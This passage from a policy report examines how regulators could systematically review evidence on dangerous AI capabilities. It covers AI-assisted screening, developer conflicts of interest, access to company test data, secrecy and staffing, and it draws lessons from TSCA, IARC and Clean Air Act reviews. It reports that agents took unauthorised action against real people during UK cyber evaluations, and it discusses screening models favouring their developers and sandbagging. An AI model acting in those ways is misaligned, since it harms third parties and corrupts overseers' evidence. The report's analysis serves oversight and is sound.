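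Published results vary widely. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model kept every study that a living review eventually included and cut the work of each update by about 80%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. Two kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review. The third, Qwen 2.5, saved the most work but kept only 77% to 89%. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* reports sensitivity of 82% to 93% on two liver topics. The two models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* had sensitivities of 67.5% and 80%, too low for either to exclude studies on its own.

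*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, one of the harder tests, ran 515 prompts on four reviews published after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Average sensitivity was 83.6%, and the models kept nearly two-thirds of the irrelevant records. That average includes many poor prompts, which a real team would discard. Most of these studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better, so the evidence on AI screening is out of date for the same reason as the evidence on AI capabilities.

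A sensitivity of 90% may be too low when there are few uplift trials to find. Suppose 11 relevant trials exist and the model's mistakes are independent. At 90% sensitivity, the model has a 69% chance of missing at least one. At 96%, roughly the mean across nine studies in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, the chance is still 36%. If it missed the laboratory trial, reviewers would conclude that AI helps novices with biology in general.

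Reviewers can also easily overestimate a model's sensitivity from a small pilot. In the 195 medical reviews, an average of 2.94% of the records found ended up in the review. At that rate, 100 random records contain about three relevant ones. If a model keeps all three, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its sensitivity is still only 37%. To show that sensitivity exceeds 95%, the model would have to keep 59 out of 59 relevant studies, and it would take about 2,000 random records to find that many. Reviewers can reach 59 with fewer records by adding studies they already know are relevant, as long as these are not all easy cases.

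Published tests often omit what a reader needs to check them. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of language models on review tasks (*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, 2026). Researchers usually adjust a prompt until it works well, so they should set aside separate records for the final measurement. For all but one of the tests (99.8%), the report did not say that researchers had done this before adjusting the prompt, though some may have. Reports averaged 0.12 out of 1 for information about the protocol and 0.30 for details of the model. Even so, nearly half the tests came with a claim, almost always qualified, that the tool was ready for practical use.

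Moghaddam and Alipour address this uncertainty in their ARISMA guidelines by giving a model a larger role only after it has proved reliable. At the lowest level of trust, a model only ranks records for people to read. At the next level, it may recommend exclusions, and a person checks every one until the model reaches a sensitivity the team set in advance. In reviews that support formal recommendations, which include a regulator's, a model may act as a second reviewer or a first filter, but people still decide what to exclude.

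Moghaddam and Alipour recommend that the team test the model again whenever its version, the prompt or the inclusion rules change, when the mix of records shifts, or when people start to overrule it more often. In a living review, they also recommend rerunning a small set of known studies at every update. They refined these recommendations with 21 experts and don't claim that any single threshold would suit every review.

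Models have been less reliable at extracting data than at screening. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an evaluation in which accuracy on figures such as means and standard deviations was as low as 24% to 56%. They want a person to check every number that enters a synthesis. Saeri and colleagues stopped relying on models for extraction because they sometimes invented, merged or left out measures.

### When the model's maker is under review

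Moghaddam and Alipour note that AI tools shift some control over a review to the companies that sell them. This becomes a direct conflict of interest if, for example, reviewers use Claude to screen evidence about Anthropic's models. Nobody seems to have measured how large the resulting bias is, but it could arise unintentionally. A model may reflect its developer's view of the developer's own safety research. Its safeguards may also stop it from screening papers on pathogens or hacking, which the review most needs. Reviewers should therefore keep any record that the model refuses to screen.

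The review team can test whether a screening model favours its own developer by giving it pairs of abstracts that differ only in the developer's name. Suppose the model treats the two versions differently in 12 of 200 pairs, and favours its developer in ten of those 12. If it had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the team should probably use another model. Removing company and product names before screening also helps, although a model may still identify the developer from a familiar benchmark score.

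Screening with models from two competing developers, and keeping every record that either model selects, is safer than relying on one model. If each model finds 90% of relevant studies and their errors are independent, together they find 99%. In practice they will find fewer, because models trained on similar text tend to miss similar studies. One of the two could be an open-weight model run on the regulator's own computers, so that its version cannot change during the review.

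It is still unacceptable for a developer's model to appraise that developer's own studies, because errors in appraisal are harder to catch than errors in screening. A wrongly excluded paper can turn up again through a citation or an expert. But if the model is slightly too lenient about weak elicitation, the error goes straight into the certainty rating, where a reader is unlikely to notice it.

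## Staff, access to company data, and secrecy

Reviewers who avoid developers' software still depend on developers for evidence, because many of the most informative results are in company files. Reviewers can learn more if developers volunteer those results, if a regulator demands them, or if outside evaluators retest the models.

### Three ways to see more

In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that President Trump presented. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their models can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. When a developer volunteers a report, reviewers can look for contradictions in it and compare it with outside tests of the same model, but they can't tell what the developer left out.

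Many developers volunteer little information. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of downloadable models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices that the paper proposes, and most met none. Developers had never promised to follow those particular practices, but the result suggests that reviewers will find few evaluation records for many of these models.

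Voluntary access can also stop suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A reviewer who finds no British results for those models should record that the institute may never have had access to them.

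The most direct way to detect selective publication is for a regulator with legal powers to demand a list of every test a developer ran, along with the transcripts, and compare both with the system card. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, some of them about model safety and outside evaluations. Developers risk fines for misleading answers, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The EU's panel of independent experts can also prompt such requests. Some American laws require narrower disclosures.

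A regulator gets only the records that exist and that it thought to ask for. If a developer never tested a model with its safeguards removed, it has no record of such a test to hand over. Interviewing staff helps with this. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that EU officials can question company staff during investigations and have opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

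Outside evaluators can check the model itself, and if they get it to complete a task, the reviewer no longer has to take the developer's word that it can. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. A failed test is hard to interpret when evaluators have little time with the model. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers.

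Suppose the cap allows 100 runs a day, and a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs. Testers with three days of access have a 74% chance of never seeing it. With three weeks, the chance falls to 12%.

Developers want to protect their models, and evaluators want to protect their questions, which a developer could use in training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly. The London think tank RUSI warns that every new way into a model is also an opportunity for theft or espionage, according to Bug's Croatian news report *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. Some of the biggest risks RUSI identifies are mundane, such as stolen passwords and former users who can still log in.

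| Source of results | What a reviewer can verify | What a reviewer cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whether the published account is consistent and agrees with outside tests | Whether the developer ran other tests |
| Compelled disclosure | Whether published results match the developer's records | Whether the records are complete, and what untried tests would have found |
| Outside testing | Whether the model can do a task under the evaluator's conditions | Whether it has abilities that the evaluator failed to draw out |

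A regulator can combine the last two by requiring a full list of tests and having evaluators repeat a random sample. Suppose a developer lists 60 tests and evaluators repeat six. If the developer misreported 20, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it misreported only three, the chance is 28%. Random checks therefore deter widespread misreporting, but evaluators should also repeat the few tests that the decision depends on.

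### Restricted and public versions

Reviewers will sometimes obtain results they should not publish. A transcript might contain the step an attacker was missing, or a government might have classified the test. Reviewers can then write a full report for readers with clearance and a summary for the public.

In most cases, reviewers can safely publish a summary that includes the question, the protocol, the number of studies they withheld, and the certainty rating for each finding with the reasons for it. The restricted version adds the tasks, the transcripts and any details that would identify a secret source. Someone other than the developer should decide what goes in the restricted version, because a finding should not be moved there to spare the developer embarrassment.

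Reviewers should give each rating twice, once with the restricted studies and once without. If the certainty that a model helps novices is low on public evidence and moderate on all the evidence, readers can see that the higher rating depends on studies they cannot read. An outsider with clearance can compare the two versions and publicly confirm that the summary is fair, much as the STREAM standard lets an independent body vouch for withheld details. The reviewers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the government releases the file years later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the regulator used.

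Even with these precautions, secrecy means fewer people can find mistakes. SecureBio and RAND found the planning errors in the laboratory trial of novices only by reading participants' notebooks, which a public summary would have left out. A company also can't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see, which could make a restriction on its model harder to defend in court.

Officials who control the restricted version may also publish less than safety requires. In June 2026, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the center continued testing for government agencies. Reviewers inside the government could presumably still use its results, but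 everyone else lost a source of information that didn't depend on developers' accounts.

### Scarce experts and their ties

Reviewers of biological or cyber capability tests have to notice both weak elicitation and unrealistic attacks, and few people know enough to do both. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises jobs for specialists who understand AI and at least one risk area, such as CBRN or cyber offence. The contracts last one year and can be renewed for up to six years in total, and only EU citizens can apply.

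The EU unit that oversees the most capable AI models had about 36 staff in summer 2026, according to press counts. It probably needs more than 150, and rigid pay scales have slowed hiring, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS. A regulator can put two kinds of specialist on the same team. In RAND's *Canary*, a philanthropically funded project, RAND supplies policy and biosecurity researchers and METR supplies AI model evaluators.

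Many of the people who do qualify have worked for developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several ties that can bias an assessor, including depending on one client, owning shares in a developer and hoping for a job there. They cite research showing that such incentives tilt financial auditors' findings in management's favour. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

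Conflict-of-interest rules should depend on what a person will do in the review. The following would be reasonable for a regulator.

- Anyone with a current job, contract or shares at a developer under review may answer factual questions in writing, but may not appraise studies or rate certainty.
- Anyone who worked for a developer in the past two years may appraise only other companies' studies.
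- Nobody appraises a study they worked on or a test they designed.
- All reviewers publish their ties, including funding from groups that campaign for or against regulation.

A regulator could instead exclude everyone who has ever taken a developer's money. Suppose a country has 40 people with the right expertise, 30 of them have such ties, and one in five is available. The ban would cut the number of people the regulator could choose from eight to two. Those two would also be less likely to have seen how a developer tests its models, so they might not notice when a result looks reassuring because of weak elicitation.

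People can also be excluded for political reasons. In April 2026, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign as head of the American testing center days into the job. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. Written rules at least make it easier to tell whether someone was excluded over a real conflict of interest or a political dispute.

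### When testing causes harm

Collecting evidence can itself be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the institute's 122 runs of one cyber challenge. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. By October it had resumed most testing.

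The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access makes the tests safer but possibly less realistic, which could lower the scores. Reviewers should therefore record whether a British cyber result predates the changes, and should not treat a later drop in scores as proof that models have become less capable.

Pauses in testing also leave gaps in the evidence. Anthropic suspended outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If several developers use the same evaluator, one faulty setup can affect all their results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that clients require a record of the configuration used for every run, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months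 later can identify the affected results.

Good tests can also be expensive. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### The Commission's outside contractors

The European Commission has hired outsiders to supply some of the expertise it lacks. Its 2025 tender had a budget of about €9 million in six lots. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the breakdown:

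| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

Under the first five lots of the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors build risk models and evaluation tools that only the Commission can see. The notice also calls for a standard reporting template, regular briefings on new developments and, on request, uplift studies. These would help a reviewer a great deal, but the notice does not call for a systematic review.

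The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. The other members are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. SecureBio (2026) says its own work will last three years. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million over that period, each of the six organisations will receive an average of €100,000 a year, which might cover one specialist.

The Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for its work on loss of control. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* notes that METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. METR gained some of its expertise that way, so the Commission would lose a lot by refusing to hire it. SecureBio's position needs more care because it will add its own virology test to the Commission's tools and it helped with both of the main novice trials. The Commission should have someone else appraise that test and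 those trials.

### A minimal review team

The sketch below is for a review of one narrow question, such as whether current models help small criminal groups break into company servers. Its figures are planning assumptions, not quotes from suppliers.

- **Workload:** two people each screen 3,000 records at 60 an hour, then spend a day on each of 40 studies.
- **Pay:** a day costs £500 for ordinary staff and £1,000 for specialists and outside checkers, including overheads.
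- **Access:** developers answer information requests within six weeks.
- **Testing:** the team runs no new tests.

| Person or item | Main tasks | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | Protocol, screening, appraisal, writing | 80 | £40,000 |
| Second reviewer | Independent screening and appraisal | 80 | £40,000 |
| Information specialist | Searches, dated copies of system cards | 15 | £7,500 |
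| Statistician | Synthesis | 15 | £7,500 |
| Lawyer with clearance | Information requests, conflicts of interest, secrecy | 10 | £5,000 |
| AI evaluation specialist | Elicitation, leaked questions, signs of sandbagging | 40 | £40,000 |
| Cybersecurity specialist | Realism of the tasks | 30 | £30,000 |
| Two outside checkers | Ratings, and fairness of the public summary | 10 | £10,000 |
| Software and secure storage | | | £20,000 |
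| Reserve of 20% | | | £40,000 |
| **Total** | | **280** | **£240,000** |

The work would take 16 weeks, during which the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly double at METR's latest rate.

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Declare interests, write the protocol, send information requests |
| 3–4 | Search and screen |
| 5–12 | Extract data and appraise studies, adding developers' answers by week 8 |
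| 13–14 | Combine results and rate certainty |
| 15–16 | Outside checks, corrections, restricted and public versions |

For comparison, the British government agreed to pay the Quebec research institute Mila £720,000 to supply writers, editors and designers for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* over about ten months. The full cost was higher, because the UK institute hosts the secretariat separately, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) notice shows. The Safety Report covers the whole field but is not a systematic review. For the same £720,000, a regulator could answer three narrow questions.

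Keeping one answer current might take four staff days and one specialist day a month, or £36,000 a year. If specialists and outside checkers cost twice as much as assumed, the initial review would cost £336,000, including the larger reserve. The least certain assumption is that developers will reply within six weeks, and extra staff would not make them reply sooner. The team should therefore agree in the protocol to publish on time without late replies, name the developers that missed the deadline, and update the review when their data arrive.

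## Evidence reviews required by law in other fields

When a law requires a regulator to review evidence, legislators decide in advance some of what the regulator would otherwise choose, such as the question, the method or the timetable, and a court may later decide whether the regulator complied. American laws on chemicals and air pollution have worked this way for decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), has no such legal duty, but some governments attach legal consequences to its findings.

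### Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and overhauled it in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must now select chemicals already on the market, evaluate them, and regulate any that pose an "unreasonable risk". According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, a summary of the statute, EPA must use methods consistent with the best available science, consider factors such as relevance, uncertainty and peer review, and base its decisions on the weight of the scientific evidence.

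Those phrases don't specify a method, so EPA had to develop one. The National Academies' *The Use of Systematic Review in EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act* (2021) recounts that a 2017 rule defined the weight of the scientific evidence as "a systematic review method". EPA published its guidance in 2018, after starting its first ten evaluations. Other agencies already had methods for reviewing whether a chemical is harmful, but EPA built its own and extended it to data on people's exposure and on the chemical's physical properties, where reviewers had little experience to draw on.

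The Academies' committee concluded that the approach was not comprehensive, workable, objective or transparent. EPA had no clear protocol for its reviews. It spread the details of its searches across several documents, and some studies' scores changed from one document to the next.

The scoring system was a serious problem. EPA graded each study on many points, some of which, such as statistical significance, have nothing to do with bias, and a single unacceptable mark could remove a study from the synthesis. If staff graded a sound study on 20 points, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each, the study would have a 33% chance of exclusion. The committee wanted EPA to screen out fatally flawed studies at the start, keep the rest, and allow for their weaknesses when combining results. It also asked for a public handbook and acknowledged that the law's tight deadlines had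 made EPA's job harder.

EPA promised a new approach the same month, according to AIHA's *EPA to Update "Systematic Review" Approach for Chemical Risk Evaluations* (2021). The agency dropped the 2018 model, but Inside EPA's *Academics Renew Calls For Bolstered TSCA Systematic Review Model* describes complaints that a later draft repeated earlier flaws.

EPA also removed its written definitions of best available science and weight of the scientific evidence in its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). It said it was still fully committed to meeting the law's requirements, as quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In 2025 EPA proposed to restore the definition of weight of the scientific evidence and to let evaluations leave out exposures that its other programmes address, according to Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation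 Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*. Environmental Protection Network objects in *EPN Comments on TSCA Chemical Evaluation* (2025) that the proposal largely brings back the 2017 procedures. EPA sent the final version to the White House for review on 4 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026).

In September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out EPA's 2022 risk finding for the solvent methylene chloride and the 2024 rule that banned most of its uses. In 2020, EPA had found that 47 of 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk, assuming that workers wore adequate protective equipment. In 2022, under a new administration, it dropped that assumption and made a single finding for the whole chemical. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* explains that the judges required a separate finding for each use. They also criticised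 EPA for basing its short-term and long-term exposure limits on one study each, effectively ignoring contrary data. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) adds that EPA cannot dismiss information in its record without a robust justification.

A fuller synthesis might have answered the complaint about single studies, but the dispute over the whole-chemical finding was about what the Act means, so a synthesis could not have resolved it. Legislators could avoid a similar dispute over AI by stating whether the regulator must make a finding for each model, each use or a whole class of models.

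EPA may also need substantial evidence when it decides not to regulate. In May 2026, another appeals court sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate some sources of exposure. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the ruling was based on a part of the Act that applies only to certain persistent chemicals.

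EPA is far behind schedule, according to the same update. Under a court-approved agreement, it had to finish eleven evaluations in 2026, and by the middle of the year it had finished one. It completed its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and had to issue a final rule within two years, but it was still preparing that rule in mid-2026.

### How IARC classifies a hazard

IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer in people at all, which is a narrower question than EPA's. It does not estimate how many cases to expect or say what governments should do.

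A working group of outside scientists rates three kinds of evidence separately: studies of people, studies of animals, and mechanistic evidence about how the substance might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA. The group then combines the ratings under published rules, last revised in 2019. A simplified version of the rules follows.

| Category | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people |
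| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | At least two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| Group 3: not classifiable | None of the three, or strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in people |

Human evidence is "limited" when a causal link is credible but the reviewers can't confidently rule out chance, bias or some other cause.

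With rules like these, anyone can see which new finding would change the category. An AI regulator could state in advance which combinations of evidence make a capability "demonstrated" or "probable", then rate uplift studies, tests of a model alone and incident records separately.

People mistake IARC's cancer categories for a measure of danger. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although smoking causes far more deaths. An AI capability label would invite the same mistake unless the regulator published it with an estimate of the likely harm.

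### Two answers on glyphosate

In 2015, IARC put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A, citing sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, limited evidence in humans and supportive mechanistic evidence. Many regulators have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer.

The reviewers were partly answering different questions. A joint committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded in 2016 that glyphosate in people's diets was unlikely to cause cancer, according to the FactCheck.org article *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). This is compatible with IARC's finding, since a substance could harm someone who sprays it for decades but be harmless in the traces left on food.

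But EPA disagreed about the hazard as well, calling glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer. The agencies' different rules about sources matter here. IARC considers only publicly available studies, whereas EPA also counts unpublished studies that manufacturers submit to get a pesticide approved. IARC's rule lets others challenge the evidence but may exclude well-run experiments. EPA's rule brings in more data, but much of it comes from companies with a financial interest in the result.

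Public availability does not guarantee independence either. A review published in 2000 found no health risk from Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate product, and became one of the most cited papers on the subject. Truthdig's *Can the EPA Even Assess Toxic Threats Anymore?* describes company emails released in 2017 that indicate Monsanto employees largely drafted the review. Monsanto denies this. The paper was not retracted until December 2025, according to Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026).

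The human studies are also open to interpretation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (2016) found that the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, was 1.3 times as high in people who had used glyphosate as in people who had not, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.6. EPA (2020) appraised a later meta-analysis that focused on the most heavily exposed people, on the hypothesis that any effect would be clearest in them. It concluded more firmly that glyphosate products raise the risk. But a large government study of agricultural workers, published in 2017, found no association.

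In 2026, a federal research institute reviewed the evidence again. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) set the rules for reviewing human studies, and a matching protocol by Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026) covered animal studies. Each team sent its draft for peer review and finished revising it within eight weeks.

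The review of human studies came out in November, less than eight months after its protocol. The reviewers narrowed 809 articles to 11 publications, according to *Glifosato e tumori*, an Italian report from Il Fatto Alimentare. They found "some evidence" of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and judged the evidence on multiple myeloma and Hodgkin lymphoma inconclusive.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who requested the review, has long criticized glyphosate and was once on a legal team that won a verdict over Roundup. Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link* quotes a Kennedy ally as saying that glyphosate now meets every EPA criterion for a likely carcinogen. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, objects that the review contains no new data and that the existing data give little support for a link. The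 protocol lets both sides check whether the reviewers changed their rules after seeing the studies, though it can't settle the dispute.

An official finding that a product is dangerous or safe can have large legal effects. California listed glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 because of IARC's classification, although courts later blocked the warning labels that the listing would have required. In the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto's owner, Bayer, is not liable for failing to warn of Roundup's alleged risks when EPA has repeatedly maintained its safety. Yet EPA reviews a pesticide only every 15 years, and its previous broad search of the glyphosate literature dated from 2017 (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026). AI developers would probably use an official finding of safety in the same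 way, which is another reason to give such findings an expiry date.

### Air pollution standards every five years

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit six widespread pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. Since 1980, it has required EPA to review the science and the limits at least every five years, even if no one has raised a concern.

EPA staff begin with an Integrated Science Assessment, which gathers the research on one pollutant. For each type of harm, they rate the evidence on a five-step scale from "causal relationship" to "not likely to be a causal relationship". They then write a separate policy assessment that sets out which limits the evidence could support. The National Academies urged EPA's chemicals office to adopt standard descriptions like those on the five-step scale.

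The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews drafts of both documents and recommends whether to change the limit. By law it has seven members, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. EPA may reject the committee's advice but must explain why if its proposal differs in an important way. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits, so the health evidence counts for more than usual.

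A legally required evidence review still does not determine what limit the regulator sets. In 2020 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. A new administration reopened the decision, added newer studies to the same science assessment, and lowered the limit to 9 in 2024.

A statutory role does not fully protect the advisers either. *EPA must use the best available science* (Frey, 2025) is by a former chair of the committee. During the first Trump administration, EPA replaced several independent scientists on its advisory boards, including Frey, with people who had ties to the industries it regulates. The Government Accountability Office found that EPA had departed from established practice. Frey and others then formed their own panel, which continued to offer advice. In 2025 the second Trump administration was preparing to replace every member of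 two EPA advisory boards.

EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. It completed ozone reviews in 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, with gaps of about eleven, seven and five years. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a lawsuit and a court order. The deadline is useful largely because outsiders can sue when EPA misses it, and a judge can then set a date that is harder to ignore. The agreement on TSCA evaluations also came from a lawsuit.

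### Choosing among the designs

| | TSCA | IARC | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EPA names a chemical as high priority | IARC selects a substance, with outside advice | The calendar |
| Deadline | About three years for the evaluation, then two for a final rule | None in law | Five years |
| Method | Broad standards in the Act; EPA fills in the details | Published rules for combining three kinds of evidence | Science assessment with five standard ratings |
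| Independence | EPA staff decide, with outside peer review | Outside scientists choose the category | EPA staff assess; an outside committee reviews |
| Effect on the decision | EPA must regulate an unreasonable risk | None directly, but governments may act on it | EPA keeps or changes the limit, and explains departures from advice |

An AI law could borrow from all three. A fixed schedule is a good trigger because an agency cannot avoid a review by declining to start one, though AI would also need reviews triggered by major model releases. IARC's use of outside scientists suits the rating of evidence, since they have less reason to fit the rating to a policy. Officials would then decide what to do and explain any departure from the scientists' advice. Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder for a new government to replace all the advisers at once.

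The review method belongs in a public handbook rather than the statute. EPA's experience shows that a phrase like "weight of the scientific evidence" leaves most of the method undefined, but a detailed procedure written into law in 2016 would have been hard to correct after the Academies' report. Legislators could require a protocol, an appraisal of every included study and a certainty rating, and let the regulator update the rest of the method after public comment.

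### Where the comparison with AI fails

All three systems depend on a drug or chemical staying the same from one study to the next. A late review of lead is harmful because people keep breathing lead, but the earlier studies still describe the same substance.

Even chemical products can vary. Glyphosate weedkillers contain other ingredients, and EPA's new assessment will cover whole formulations, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). The difference between glyphosate and a full formulation resembles that between a bare AI model and one with tools and safeguards. But glyphosate is not expected to become more toxic from year to year, while new AI models may be more capable than earlier ones.

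TSCA allows three years for one evaluation. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double ten times in that period. A court case could add years. The judges in the methylene chloride case ruled about two years after EPA issued its rule, and most developers would replace an AI model within that time.

A mandated AI review therefore can't assess named products one at a time. TSCA lets EPA act on a category of similar chemicals, and an AI law could likewise let a regulator make findings about all models above a stated level of capability. A finding would cover any new model in that category from the day of its release, unless its developer showed that it differed in a relevant way. Legislators would need to write this rule into the law explicitly, because a court might otherwise demand separate evidence for every model.

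## Evidence gathering under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work of gathering evidence on dangerous capabilities among AI developers, a panel of outside scientists and the European Commission. It mostly lets them choose their own methods, and it does not require anyone to carry out a systematic review.

Developers gather the largest share of the evidence. Those with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale risks specific to such models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments for these developers. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

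### What developers look for

Signatories to the Code gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk they identify under Measure 3.1. This means data and research not tied to one model, such as data on how often criminals break into hospital networks or research on which laboratory skills novices lack. The suggested methods are web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, checks of training data, studies of past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or interviews with the public.

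Developers use this information to design their tests and to model how a capability could lead to harm. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using anything from a word such as "moderate" to a probability distribution.

Model-independent information also helps developers decide which risks to assess. A recital in the Code recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where data are too sparse or poor for a complete assessment. Under the recital, developers should therefore extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so a developer would struggle to justify omitting a risk merely because no study had demonstrated it. But the recital sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be before a developer adds safeguards.

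Signatories also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories considered combining their forecasts into an industry view. They would need to decide how to weight the forecasts, which are not independent because the companies read much of the same research.

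### Strict rules for tests, loose rules for literature

Measure 3.1 gives very little guidance on how to search. The breadth and depth should be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the developer decides what that means. A developer could review the literature on biological risk and find the 2026 laboratory trial of novices, where AI made little or no difference, but miss the computer-based trial, where AI helped a lot. The developer would still have done a literature review, and nothing in Measure 3.1 clearly makes the omission a breach.

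The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still object. Another recital says that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, and a search that misses one of the two main trials hardly meets that standard. However, the Code explicitly requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing, risk modelling and risk estimation, and Measure 3.1 lacks those words, so a developer could reasonably argue that the drafters meant to be less demanding about searches.

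The Code is much more specific about tests of the model itself.

| Review stage | Tests of the developer's own model | Model-independent information |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The AI Office receives all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | No required sources, search dates or inclusion rules |
| Appraisal | Tests must be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test | No required appraisal of studies |
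| Staff | Teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk | No required qualifications |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators also test the model, with some exceptions | None required |
| Synthesis | Developers take the results into account in a risk estimate | The same, with no rule for weighing conflicting studies |

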